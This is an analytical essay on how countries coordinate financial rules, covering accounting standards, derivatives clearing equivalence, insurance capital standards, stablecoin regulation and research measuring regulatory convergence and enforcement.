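An international committee, the IASB's predecessor, was already writing its own standards. Simmons did not expect it to matter much, because its standards had little credibility unless the SEC accepted them, and those the SEC had accepted were close to American practice. But she noticed that the EU would rather try to influence the committee than openly adopt American rules, which would have been harder politically.

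### Europe makes the other choice

In July 2002, the EU adopted Regulation 1606/2002, requiring its listed companies to use the international standards from 2005 in their consolidated accounts, which cover a parent company and its subsidiaries. The Commission had announced this plan in 2000, so the collapse of the American energy company Enron in late 2001 cannot explain the choice, although it had damaged the reputation of American accounting.

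The EU regulation covered every listed company, including the many that would never seek a listing in New York. It also gave countries outside the EU a stronger reason to adopt the international standards, because they could now expect their companies' accounts to be comparable with those in a market large enough to rival the American one. The standards had become a second focal point, an option that people choose largely because they expect others to choose it.

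Simmons had used Canada as an example of a country whose accounting followed its large neighbour's, but Canada moved its listed companies to the international standards in 2011. In *The International Politics of IFRS Harmonization*, Ramanna (2013) finds from field studies in Canada, China and India that domestic politics shaped each country's policy. He also considers how close a country is to those with power at the IASB and how much power it could gain there itself. A country could hope for some influence over an international board, but very little over the FASB.

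The IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts more than 140 jurisdictions that require the international standards, but this count gives Bhutan the same weight as the United States. The Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards around the world* (2018) found that the jurisdictions requiring the standards made up 87 percent of those surveyed but only 47 percent of world GDP. Japan and Switzerland allowed companies to use the standards but didn't require it. An older count reported by CTMfile showed that 27,000 of the 49,000 companies on the world's largest exchanges used the standards. Most of the other 22,000 were in a few countries, including China, India and Japan.

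Dividing the world into two blocs is a simplification. China and India have national standards that borrow heavily from the international ones but don't match them completely. Even the EU approves each new standard separately, and in 2004 it left out part of a standard on financial instruments. Fewer than two dozen banks were using that exception, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Analysis of the IFRS jurisdiction profiles* (2018).

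### The merger that stopped halfway

In 2002 the two boards also agreed to try to remove the differences between their standards. At a meeting in Norwalk, Connecticut, they promised to make their existing standards compatible as soon as practicable and to coordinate future work. The Norwalk agreement had no legal force and set no firm deadline.

The boards made considerable progress toward common standards on some subjects. In 2014 they issued nearly identical standards on when a company may count a sale as revenue. They also agreed that companies should put most leases on the balance sheet, but disagreed on how to report the cost each year.

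The American and international standard-setters did not agree on how banks should account for future loan losses. Suppose a bank makes five-year loans of 100 and expects to lose 1 each year. American rules require it to recognise the whole expected loss of 5 at the start, ignoring interest. The international standard requires it to recognise at first only the losses it expects from defaults in the next twelve months, about 1, and to recognise the full expected loss if the loans become much riskier. Two banks with the same loans can therefore report different profits if they follow different standards.

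The SEC made these differences matter less to foreign companies. Until 2007, a foreign company listed in the United States had to show how its profit and assets would differ under American rules. The SEC then dropped this requirement, known as reconciliation, for companies using the international standards exactly as the IASB issued them. Companies using a national variation still had to reconcile their accounts, which gave other countries a reason not to modify the standards.

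In 2008 the SEC proposed a roadmap that could have required American companies to start switching to the international standards in 2014. But in July 2012 its staff published a report that made no recommendation. The staff had found little support for adopting the standards outright, and raised concerns about the cost of switching and how the IASB was funded. The SEC never required the switch.

### Why the two sets survived

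Switching to international standards would have been expensive for American companies. The SEC estimated in its roadmap that each of the large companies it expected to switch first would pay about $32 million. Switching would also have brought less obvious costs, because many American loan contracts and state and federal rules refer to American accounting standards.

Switching to the international standards would also have raised some American companies' tax bills. Suppose a retailer buys one item for 60 and an identical one later for 100, then sells one for 120. American rules let it assume that it sold the newer item, for a profit of 20. American tax law generally lets a company use this method on its tax return only if it also uses it in its accounts, and the international standards do not allow it. If the retailer instead assumed that it sold the older item, its profit would be 60, and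 at a tax rate of 21 percent the tax on the sale would rise from 4.2 to 12.6.

A large European company had more to gain from a single standard, at least until 2007, when the SEC decided to accept international accounts. That decision was a form of recognition, and the EU accepted American accounts as equivalent the following year. In the earlier example of two centres with different rules, a common rule saved each centre 2 points, so it was worth adopting if switching took away less than 4. If recognition already provides most of that benefit, a common rule might save each centre only 0.5, and would be worth adopting only if switching took away less than 1.

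The timing fits this explanation, although other things changed too. The financial crisis occupied regulators, and Mary Schapiro, who became the SEC's chair in January 2009, said she would not feel bound by her predecessor's roadmap. Recognition probably made it easy to give up on a merger that was already in trouble.

Control of the IASB was another obstacle. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that writing technical standards is political even when private experts do it, and that a country has more influence when its domestic institutions fit well with the international body. The United States had one well-established accounting board, which could learn of proposals early and present a single position, whereas continental Europe's arrangements were more fragmented. Their argument implies that American experts would have had a lot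 of influence over the IASB, even though American companies did not use its standards.

Europe could threaten not to use the IASB's standards. In October 2008, European governments wanted banks to be allowed to reclassify some assets so that falling market prices would do less damage to their reported profits. The EU was prepared to change the standard on its own, and the IASB amended it within days, without its usual public consultation. European officials could point out that American banks already had similar flexibility. American critics, however, took the episode as a sign that the board would give way to its largest users. Congress put similar pressure on the FASB, the American standard-setter, a few months later, so American control did not guarantee independence either.

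Simmons was right that market access matters, but the result was two fairly stable groups instead of one rule. Most companies gain from using the same standards as their neighbours and lose little when a distant market uses different ones. Simmons was also right that the spillover was small, so the United States had little reason to force a choice between the two.

The two sets are also closer than German and American rules were in 1993. Both now aim mainly to inform investors, as the American rules already did, so in that sense the content moved in the direction Simmons expected. Daimler switched from American to international standards in 2007 and left the New York exchange in 2010.

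### Could the United States reopen the arrangement?

In September 2025, Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, told an OECD meeting in Paris that the agency might reconsider the 2007 arrangement. ESG Dive notes that he was a commissioner when the SEC adopted the rule. He objected to the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the IFRS Foundation set up in 2021 alongside the IASB to write standards on climate and other sustainability risks. According to Linklaters' *SEC Could Reconsider Whether Non-U.S. IFRS Issuers Must Reconcile to U.S. GAAP*, Atkins said a review could follow if the Foundation's other commitments kept the IASB from receiving "full, stable funding".

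The Foundation answered that it funds the two boards separately. But the IASB does have a funding problem. The IFRS Foundation (2025) reported that only just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require IASB standards help pay for them. A country's companies can use the standards whether or not it contributes, so each government has a reason to let others pay. The problem predates the sustainability board, as the SEC's staff had complained about funding in 2012.

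The Foundation has since cut staff costs by 15 percent and decided to shrink each board gradually from 14 members to 10. In August 2026 its trustees approved a five-year financing plan for both boards. For the IASB, the priorities are contributions that keep up with inflation and payments from every jurisdiction that uses its standards, as the IFRS Foundation (2026) explained in March.

The SEC has not carried out the threat so far. In May 2026 it proposed large changes to company reporting but left the rules for foreign companies alone for now, according to Mondaq's *SEC Delivers On Promise Of Reforms*. Some lawyers expect that to change, and Mondaq's *Foreign Private Issuers In 2026* describes a broader American move away from deferring to foreign companies' home rules.

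If the SEC restored reconciliation, foreign companies listed in New York would again pay for the extra work. That would give the SEC some influence over how the Foundation spends its money. It would probably not persuade many countries to adopt American standards, because most companies that use the international ones are not listed in the United States.

### Slower progress on sustainability

The EU backed the accounting standards, but no large market has yet backed the sustainability standards in the same way. The ISSB published the first two in June 2023. The Foundation says more than 45 jurisdictions now use them, but ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB* reports that companies in only 18 will be issuing reports by 2027. The Foundation's larger totals have included jurisdictions still adopting the standards or using them in some other way.

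In the United States, the SEC has proposed rescinding its own climate disclosure rules, according to Mondaq's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026). The ISSB asks only for information that could influence investors. The EU has written its own sustainability standards, which also ask companies to report their effects on people and the environment. A company that follows the EU's standards should therefore already have much of the information the ISSB asks for, so this split may cost companies less than the one in accounting did before 2007.

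## How do countries do business across rules that stay different?

The SEC's acceptance of accounts prepared under international standards was a form of recognition. Regulators have also used recognition for derivatives and insurance, where national rules still differ.

The host country, where the foreign firm wants to do business, usually judges the firm's home rules. If it approves them, the firm can follow its home rules for some or all of that business instead of both countries' rules. The host normally keeps the power to withdraw its approval.

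The host country can compare the text of the two rules or their results. Suppose the host requires brokers to keep records for seven years, while the home country requires only five but has its regulator receive a copy of every record and keep it for ten. The home rule would pass only if the host compared results, since an investigator could find the records under either country's rules.

### When two countries regulate the same trade

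In September 2009, after derivatives had spread losses through the financial system, the G20 leaders pledged that all standardised derivatives would go through central clearing houses by the end of 2012. A clearing house steps between the two sides of a contract, so each side has a claim on the clearing house instead of on the other. It protects itself by collecting margin, which is collateral against future losses.

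The leaders did not settle whose rules would apply to cross-border trades. Suppose a bank in Paris and a bank in New York agree a swap. If each country wants the swap reported to its own database, the banks can report it twice. But if each country requires them to clear it through a clearing house that it has approved, and no clearing house has both approvals, the banks cannot legally make the trade.

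The United States applied its derivatives rules to many foreign trades. Congress had extended the rules to activity abroad with a direct and significant connection to American commerce. In July 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American derivatives markets, issued guidance on what this meant. It applied the rules to foreign branches of American banks, for example, and to many trades by foreign firms whose debts an American parent guaranteed. The CFTC had a good reason to regulate activity abroad, because the insurer AIG had run up many of its ruinous derivatives losses through a London unit, and the American government had paid for the rescue.

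The guidance also offered substituted compliance, the CFTC's name for recognition. In December 2013 the agency accepted parts of the rules of Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It mostly accepted foreign rules on how a dealer runs its business, such as risk management, but far fewer on individual trades. ISDA, the industry's trade association, reported that European and American dealers traded euro interest-rate swaps with each other much less after American rules on trading platforms took effect that autumn. In 2020 the CFTC replaced much of the guidance with binding rules that applied to somewhat fewer foreign trades.

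### The clearing-house dispute

European banks also used American clearing houses, and EU law let them keep doing so on favourable terms, including lower capital requirements, only if the European Commission found the American rules equivalent. A bank with 1,000 of exposure to an approved clearing house applies a risk weight of 2 percent and needs 1.6 of capital. If the weight for an unapproved one were, say, 20 percent, the bank would need 16. A&O Shearman's *EU-US Agreement on Regulation of Central Counterparties* (2016) describes an impasse that had threatened to paralyse the markets.

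Much of the dispute was about margin. For exchange-traded contracts, European rules required enough margin to cover two days of losses, while American rules required enough to cover one. But American clearing houses collected margin on each customer's position separately, while European ones could let a broker offset one customer's position against another's.

Suppose the margin per contract is 10 for one day and 14 for two days. The two-day margin is less than double because prices do not move the same way every day, so likely losses grow more slowly than time. One broker holds 100 contracts for itself. A second broker has one customer who has bought 100 contracts and another who has sold 60 of the same kind.

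| Position | American method | European method |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's own 100 contracts | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Two customers, 100 bought and 60 sold | 1,600 | 560 |

So the European rule was stricter for brokers' own positions, but the American rule could be much stricter for customers' positions, a difference a regulator would have missed by comparing only the number of days.

The European Commission and the CFTC announced a settlement on 10 February 2016, after more than three years of negotiation, according to Dechert's *European Commission and CFTC Publish Announcement on EU/US Clearing Equivalence* (2016). Under the terms set out in CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016), the European Commission would find the CFTC's rules equivalent, so that American clearing houses could serve EU customers under American rules. In return, each clearing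 house that wanted this access had to confirm that it collected two days' margin on its members' own exchange-traded positions. It also had to limit sudden jumps in margin during a crisis and hold enough resources to survive the default of its two largest members. American farm contracts traded and cleared in the United States were exempt from these conditions.

The EU also made a concession on customers' margin. Its securities regulator, ESMA, was consulting on letting European clearing houses use a standard similar to the American one, and the two sides agreed that the EU should adopt it quickly. The CFTC's staff, in turn, would propose accepting most EU requirements as comparable and would simplify registration. European clearing houses still had to register with the CFTC, so the United States kept more direct control over them than the EU had over American ones.

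The Commission's March 2016 decision would let firms comply with only one set of rules, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European Commission adopts equivalence decision for central counterparties (‘CCPs’) in USA* (2016). The negotiation had also made the rules more alike, as each side moved towards the other on the kind of margin where its own rule was weaker. The CFTC and the Commission said their rules were already similar because both had used the same international principles. Recognition was easier here because regulators had already partly harmonised their rules.

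### Why does Britain have only temporary approval?

Having similar rules does not guarantee lasting access to a foreign market. Britain's largest clearing house, LCH in London, clears most of the world's interest-rate swaps, including those in euros. Britain applied EU law until the end of 2020 and kept nearly identical rules afterwards, but the EU recognised them only for a limited period, which it has extended more than once. The extension it granted in January 2025 runs until June 2028.

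The EU is more worried about control in a crisis. A clearing house that suddenly demands more margin can make it harder for banks, and even governments, to borrow. LCH demanded more margin on Irish government bonds in 2010, during the euro area's debt crisis. A British supervisor has no duty to put the euro area first. Some EU governments also want the business for Paris or Frankfurt, and it is hard to tell how much of the policy this explains.

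Suddenly withdrawing recognition from British clearing houses would hurt the EU too, because its banks would have to move or close large numbers of contracts. ESMA advised in 2021 that the costs of withdrawing recognition from the most important British services outweighed the benefits. The EU has instead given ESMA more power over large foreign clearing houses, and since June 2025 it has required some firms to keep an active account at a clearing house inside the EU. These measures should make a later withdrawal less disruptive for the EU, and therefore easier to threaten.

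### Two ways to measure an insurer's capital

Insurance supervisors used recognition to save a common standard that the United States would not apply as written. They had been working on the Insurance Capital Standard since 2013, according to Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2025), and members of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors adopted it in December 2024. It covers large insurance groups that operate in at least three jurisdictions and write at least a tenth of their premiums abroad. Supervisors had identified 59 such groups.

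The standard measures a whole group on one common basis and values its promises at current interest rates. The American alternative, the Aggregation Method, adds up the capital that the group's companies have, and the capital they need, mainly under the local rules each company already follows.

The two methods can value the same insurer's liabilities differently. A promise to pay 100 in twenty years is worth about 46 today at an interest rate of 4 percent, and about 55 at 3 percent. If rates fall from 4 to 3 percent after the insurer sells the policy, a method based on current rates raises the liability to 55 at once, while a method that keeps the rate from the time of sale leaves it at 46. Neither figure is simply wrong, since the insurer does not have to pay for twenty years, but the higher one can lead the supervisor to step in much sooner. ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Makes Peace With International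 Insurance Capital Standards Group* (2024) reports that American regulators had argued the international standard would hurt American life and annuity insurers.

In 2017 the IAIS acknowledged the American method as a possible route to its goal. It later drew up criteria meant neither to exclude the method in advance nor to give it "a free pass". In November 2024 it concluded that the method "provides a basis" for comparable outcomes, not that the outcomes were already comparable. The United States still had to address interest-rate risk and the point at which supervisors step in (IAIS, 2024).

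The IAIS plans to test the final American method in the same way as other countries' rules. The method must be at least as prudent as the international standard and prompt supervisors to act at a similar point. Countries were due to assess themselves in 2026, with more intensive reviews to start in 2027 if the countries concerned agree. American state regulators created a working group for this in early 2025. In spring 2026 the group was discussing a draft outline of its review, according to Mondaq's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026). So the IAIS accepted the American method before the United States had finished it, probably because a global standard without American insurers would have been worth much less.

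### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. CoinGape's *GENIUS Act Update* (2026) put the market at $302 billion in October 2026, including $183 billion of the largest coin, USDT. Its issuer, Tether, is based in El Salvador, so rules on foreign issuers affect more than half the market.

The EU regulates stablecoins under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), and the United States under the GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that both treat stablecoins much like electronic money and require issuers to hold at least one dollar or euro in safe reserves for every dollar or euro of coins they issue. Neither lets issuers pay interest to holders, although the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) notes that the American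 act does not stop exchanges from paying it to their customers.

MiCA, the EU's crypto-asset law, applies to fiat-backed stablecoins offered in the EU wherever the issuer is based, and only an EU-regulated bank or electronic-money institution may issue them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fiat-Backed Stablecoin Regulation Compared* (2025). A foreign company therefore needs an authorised company inside the EU to issue them there, however good its home rules are.

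The American act, published as *119th Congress Public Law 27*, allows recognition of foreign issuers. The Treasury must find that the issuer's home country has a comparable regime, and that country must not be under comprehensive American sanctions or on the Treasury's list of main money-laundering concerns. The issuer must also register with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, and keep enough reserves in American institutions to pay its American customers.

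The Treasury can make this finding only if the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation both recommend it. The Treasury has 210 days to decide after receiving a complete request. It can later withdraw the finding if the foreign rules are no longer comparable, but it must publish its reasons. Exchanges then have 90 days to stop selling the coins.

Even a foreign issuer whose application succeeds gets less relief than American clearing houses got from the EU. It has to accept American jurisdiction and OCC examinations. Davis Polk's *OCC proposes regulatory framework* describes the supervision the OCC proposes as essentially the same as for domestic issuers. Approval also doesn't depend on the other country admitting American coins. An earlier draft of the act relied on reciprocal agreements negotiated by the Federal Reserve, according to the Yale Journal on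 Regulation. The final act still lets the Treasury make such agreements, with a suggested target of July 2027, but the Treasury can approve a foreign regime without one.

The OCC finalised its main rule under the GENIUS Act on 21 October 2026. The rule covers foreign issuers and takes effect with the act on 18 January 2027. The National Law Review notes that rules on money laundering and sanctions will come separately. In early November, much of the other agencies' work was still at the proposal stage, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

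Under a rule the Treasury proposed in August, it would be unlawful from 18 January to issue a stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer had either an American licence or both a comparable home regime and OCC registration. Unchained's *Treasury Proposes GENIUS Act Rule Governing Offshore Stablecoins and U.S. Exchanges* reports that exchanges would have until July 2028 to stop selling coins from issuers that meet neither condition, although some limits on foreign coins would start in January. The Blockchain Association, an industry group, objected to making exchanges investigate foreign issuers with which they have no direct relationship, and wanted them to rely on public lists of prohibited coins instead.

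### Identical coins, different reserves

Some companies have tried to work around the lack of recognition in the EU by having an EU company and a foreign affiliate issue the same stablecoin. ECRI's *Stablecoins and MiCA* (2025) describes a heated dispute over whether MiCA allows this. The European Central Bank argues that it could expose European holders to risks from the foreign issuer.

For example, the EU company might hold $20 billion of reserves against $20 billion of coins it has issued, while its affiliate has issued another $80 billion. In a panic, foreign holders might bring $30 billion of coins to the EU company, because EU law entitles holders to redeem at face value at any time. The EU company would run out of money unless its affiliate sent more, and a foreign regulator might want to keep that money in its own country. In 2025 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors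 risks to the EU's financial system, recommended banning these arrangements.

Even a dollar stablecoin with perfectly safe reserves could worry the European Central Bank if Europeans began using it instead of euros. *Cryptomercantilism* argues that the American act aims to strengthen the dollar and increase demand for American government debt, while MiCA protects the EU's ability to govern its own money. These different aims make it hard for the two governments to agree on a test of whether their rules achieve comparable results.

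International standards have helped little so far. In October 2025 an FSB peer review found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how countries had applied its crypto recommendations, with stablecoin rules lagging behind those for other crypto activities. The Basel Committee had also agreed a standard for banks' own crypto holdings, due to start in January 2026. It gives the riskiest holdings a risk weight of 1,250 percent, so at a capital ratio of 8 percent a bank must hold capital equal to their full value. Even a fully backed stablecoin could fall into this group if it ran on a public blockchain that anyone can help operate. The United States and Britain declined to apply the standard as written, and in November 2025 the Committee agreed to speed up a review of parts of it.

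### Is recognition a good substitute for a common rule?

Recognition should be faster than harmonisation because neither country has to rewrite its law, but the cases support this only weakly. The clearing-house deal took more than three years even though both sides started from the same principles, and the IAIS took seven years to judge the American insurance method. But the common insurance standard took eleven years, and the United States still would not use it. Recognition kept American insurers within the scheme and let American regulators continue using a method that suited their existing rules.

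Accepting foreign rules can also encourage regulatory arbitrage. If a host country requires 8 units of capital but accepts firms from a country that requires 6, some firms will move there to hold less capital. The host can prevent this by requiring the foreign rules to achieve the same result, but it then needs to know how the foreign supervisor applies them as well as what they require. This is why the 2016 settlement provided for ESMA and the CFTC to keep exchanging information.

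The *Global Regulatory Coherence Dashboard* (2025), published by the IRSG, a British financial industry group, finds that rules are most alike where international frameworks are mature and most fragmented in newer and politically sensitive fields. For data flows, where no global agreement exists, it recommends mutual recognition based on independent standards. That seems sensible, but the lack of agreed standards also makes recognition difficult in a new field such as stablecoins.

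A host can also withhold approval for reasons unrelated to the rules. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse while it was pressing Switzerland to sign a broader treaty. Switzerland responded by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares, and much of that trading moved back to Zurich. In 2021 the Swiss government ended the treaty talks. Switzerland could retaliate because investors wanted to trade its companies' shares and had a good exchange there. A smaller country that depends on a large foreign market would have much less leverage.

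Requiring a government to publish its reasons and give notice, as the GENIUS Act does, makes it harder to withdraw recognition of another country's rules arbitrarily. The right notice period depends on the business. Ninety days may be enough for an exchange to stop selling a stablecoin, but a bank with twenty-year swaps at a foreign clearing house would need far longer to move them safely.

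## How much convergence is there when it is measured?

Researchers comparing countries have found the most convergence in the text of financial rules, though less than the number of countries that have adopted them suggests. They have found much less convergence in enforcement. Few studies measure the rules' results well.

### Did bank rules become more alike?

The broadest evidence comes from a World Bank survey in which bank regulators answer hundreds of questions about their own rules. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2013) compiled its first four rounds in *Bank Regulation and Supervision in 180 Countries from 1999 to 2011*. When a country's rule seemed to change and then change back, they checked national documents to see whether a survey answer was wrong.

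Barth and colleagues then combined the answers into indexes. The capital index runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean stricter rules. A country scores points, for example, if it uses Basel's risk weights or if its supervisors verify where a bank's capital came from. If countries are converging, their scores should bunch together, so they calculated a standard deviation for each index, normalised to make different scales comparable.

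| Index | Countries | Spread in 1999 | Spread in 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for a banking licence | 135 | 0.131 | 0.059 | −55% |
| External governance (audits, disclosure, ratings) | 33 | 0.172 | 0.107 | −37% |
| Capital rules | 108 | 0.305 | 0.235 | −23% |
| Limits on banks' activities | 105 | 0.303 | 0.285 | −6% |
| Supervisors' powers | 132 | 0.224 | 0.220 | −2% |
| Monitoring by private investors | 92 | 0.182 | 0.184 | +1% |

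The spread fell in five of the six areas, but only three of the falls were large. Barth and colleagues also wrote that divergence was greater overall in 2011, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Their other conclusion, that some rules converged while bank regulation as a whole stayed very diverse, fits the figures better.

Even the fall in spread for capital rules is probably overstated. Barth and colleagues probably normalised the spread by dividing it by the average score, so higher scores alone would shrink the result, and the median score rose from 6 to 7. Multiplying by the medians to reverse the normalisation gives a spread of about 1.8 points in 1999 and 1.6 in 2011, a fall of only about a tenth.

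Their count of outliers has a similar problem. The number of countries at least 30 percent away from the median capital score fell from 43 to 13. But the median rose from 6 to 7, so a country two points away went from 33 percent away to 29 percent and could drop out of the count without moving any closer. With a cut-off of 25 percent, which includes such a country in both years, the number of outliers fell only from 51 to 41.

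The indexes also measure how strict rules are, not how similar. With ten yes-or-no questions, two countries could each score 5 with no answers in common. Opposite changes can cancel out too. Between 1999 and 2011, the number of countries that barred banks from the insurance business fell from 40 to 19, while the number that barred them from owning non-financial companies rose from 8 to 38. Both rules count towards the index of limits on banks' activities, which hardly moved on average.

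The survey is more informative about the direction of change. Of 107 countries, 65 made their capital rules stricter between 1999 and 2011, 28 loosened them and 14 made no change. This is hard to reconcile with a worldwide race to the bottom, although the last survey round came soon after a crisis that had made strict rules popular.

A fifth round covered 160 jurisdictions. Anginer, Bertay and colleagues (2019) found in *Bank Regulation and Supervision Ten Years after the Global Financial Crisis* that a country was more likely to adopt Basel III if others in its region had. This could be copying, but neighbours also tend to have similar banks and go through the same crises. Some rules also became looser, with more countries letting banks count hybrid debt or gains from revaluing assets as part of their best-quality capital.

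### Adopting part of a standard

Counting the countries that have adopted a standard can exaggerate convergence, because each Basel standard is a bundle of rules. Jones cites a 2018 survey of 100 countries outside the Basel Committee, in which 60 based their rules on Basel I, 10 on Basel II and 30 on Basel III. The 2015 round broke the later standards into 22 components and included 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries. Of these, 19 applied no components, 21 applied one to nine, and five applied 10 to 13.

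In 2015, only three of the eleven countries and regions that Jones's project studied had adopted any part of Basel II or III. By January 2019, all except Ethiopia had adopted some part, but none had adopted all of both standards.

The Basel Committee examines its own members more closely. Its reviewers compare each member's rules with the standard and grade each component compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (December 2014) rated the EU compliant on 8 of 14 components and largely compliant on 4.

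The other two components brought the overall grade down to materially non-compliant. One covered banks that use their own models of credit risk, where the EU was too lenient on loans to governments and companies, especially small companies. The other covered the risk that a bank's partner in a derivatives contract fails. Basel III also requires capital against the losses a bank suffers when such a partner starts to look weaker, and the EU had exempted some contracts from this requirement.

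Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International Bank Standards* reported that this was the lowest grade the Committee had given any member. The United States, reviewed at the same time, was graded largely compliant overall, but the EU did slightly better on a simple count of components. According to Mondaq's *The Basel Committee issues report assessing the US implementation*, the American rules were compliant on 7 of 13 components and materially non-compliant on two, securitisation and part of the rules on trading risk. The overall grade depends on how much the reviewers think each departure matters, so it involves more judgement than a reader might expect from the list of components.

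The grade also left out some things that affect how much protection the rules give. The EU applied its version to all its banks, while the Committee was interested only in those active internationally. The reviewers also did not consider whether any bank had enough capital or how supervisors applied the rules, so a country could get the top grade even if its supervisors ignored the rules.

The Financial Stability Board has been checking how its members carried out the whole set of reforms agreed after 2008. Its *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) found the derivatives reforms largely complete, with work remaining only in jurisdictions that account for a small share of trading. Implementation of Basel III was incomplete. Countries had applied the recommendations on money market funds unevenly, and many still lacked a way to pay for winding up a large failed bank.

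Quarles described a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation" in recent years. The interim report was not meant to explain this trend. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said in its annual report that the next phase would look for the causes, and it had earlier said it expected a final report in 2026. Without that analysis, it is hard to tell whether governments have lost interest in common rules or left the most difficult ones until last.

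There is even less agreement on newer subjects. IRSG, the British industry group, counted 47 official classifications of sustainable investments in force or in development by May 2023. Its members would benefit from a single classification, so it has an interest in emphasising the differences, but 47 is still a large number.

### Laws without prosecutions

Insider trading allows an unusually clear comparison between law and enforcement because prosecutions are public. For *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk asked regulators and stock exchanges in all 103 countries that had stock markets at the end of 1998 whether the country had a law against trading on confidential information, and whether it had ever prosecuted anyone for it.

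Before 1990, 34 of the countries had a law and 9 had prosecuted someone. By the end of 1998, 87 had a law and 38 had prosecuted someone. Enforcement spread too, but the number of countries with an unused law nearly doubled, from 25 to 49. A single prosecution is also weak evidence that a country enforces its law. But some of the laws were only a few years old, and a country with a small stock market might have had few cases to bring.

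Bhattacharya and Daouk then looked at the return that investors demanded for holding a country's shares. It did not change after a country passed a law, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution. The prosecution may not have caused the whole fall, because a government that starts prosecuting may be improving its markets in other ways at the same time. Still, investors seem to have paid little attention to the law alone.

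Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz found something similar in accounting. Their 2013 paper, *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, examined whether shares became easier to trade when countries made the international accounting standards compulsory. The improvement was concentrated in five European countries that also strengthened enforcement of company reporting at about the same time, while countries that changed only the standards gained little.

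### Why governments adopt rules they don't enforce

In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political scientist Andrew Walter studied paper compliance, which he calls mock compliance, in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the 1997 financial crisis. The International Monetary Fund and foreign investors wanted these countries to adopt international standards for banks, accounting and company management. Their governments often passed the rules quickly but were much slower to enforce them.

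Walter's explanation is that compliance is both expensive for powerful domestic companies and hard for outsiders to check. Suppose a new rule makes a bank treat a loan as bad once the borrower has missed payments for three months. If a supervisor lets the bank rewrite the loan just before the deadline, the loan still looks healthy and the bank needs no extra capital. A foreign investor can read the rule but probably can't see that the loan was rewritten. Compliance was better with the International Monetary Fund's standard for publishing economic statistics, which cost companies little and anyone could check.

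Some poor enforcement is unintentional. Jones distinguishes between supervisors who choose to be lenient, supervisors who lack the staff to monitor banks properly, and banks that try to comply with complicated rules and fail. Training may help a country that is short of staff, but it probably won't help one that enforces selectively to protect well-connected banks. Staff shortages seem to be common. Anginer and colleagues found that supervision had become more complex since the 2008 crisis without a comparable increase in the number, training or experience of supervisors.

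### Asking for an untraceable company

The FATF's rules against money laundering require someone to establish who really owns a company. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested enforcement of these rules by posing as customers. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in some 180 countries that set up companies for clients. They requested confidential companies and recorded whether each firm replied and what identification it asked for.

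In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms in poorer countries also followed them more often than firms in rich ones.

The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email, so they could also test what changed a firm's behaviour. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more likely to ask for identification, even when the email referred to penalties. Offering to pay extra made them less likely to ask.

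This is much stronger evidence than a country's description of its own laws, but the researchers never bought the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. American law at the time generally did not require these firms to identify a company's owners, so the poor American result partly reflects a missing law rather than weak enforcement.

Political pressure, the p in the condition r + p > 1, helps explain the tax havens' good result. They had faced a lot of it since the blacklist of 2000, while the United States had faced almost none. How strict a financial centre is with others may therefore be a poor guide to how well it enforces the same rule at home.

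### Same rule, different capital

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) explains that the programme also examines what the Committee's rules produce in practice. In a test published in January 2013, the Committee gave a group of large international banks the same imaginary trading portfolios and asked how much capital each would need. For the most diversified portfolio, the answers ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million.

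Part of the difference came from national supervisors, who had required some banks to multiply their models' results by a larger number. The rest came largely from choices the rules left to the banks, such as how many years of past prices to use. All of these banks could have been complying fully.

The Committee published a study of ordinary lending in July 2013. Among more than 100 large banks, up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in their assets. The Committee also compared how 32 international banking groups rated the same borrowers. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky each one was. In the most extreme cases, a bank reporting a capital ratio of 10 percent might have reported 8 or 12 percent if it had judged risk as the typical bank did. For most banks, the difference was within one percentage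 point. Under the shared rule, risk weights were therefore fairly comparable for lending, and much more so than for trading.

A rise in reported capital ratios is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anginer and colleagues report that banks in the rich OECD countries raised their average ratio from 14.6 percent in 2010 to 18.7 percent in 2016. But a bank with $10 million of capital could match that rise without adding any capital if its risk-weighted assets fell from $68.5 million to $53.5 million. In their data on more than 20,000 banks, falling risk weights accompanied much of the improvement, particularly at large banks. Capital as a share of all assets rose less. The banks may have moved into safer assets or found ways to make the same assets look safer.

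Tax reporting has a more encouraging record. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households held offshore wealth worth about a tenth of world GDP, roughly the same share as a decade earlier, but that the share of this wealth evading tax had fallen by about two thirds. Nobody can observe hidden wealth directly, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how many owners now declare it, but the fall is large enough that it is probably real.

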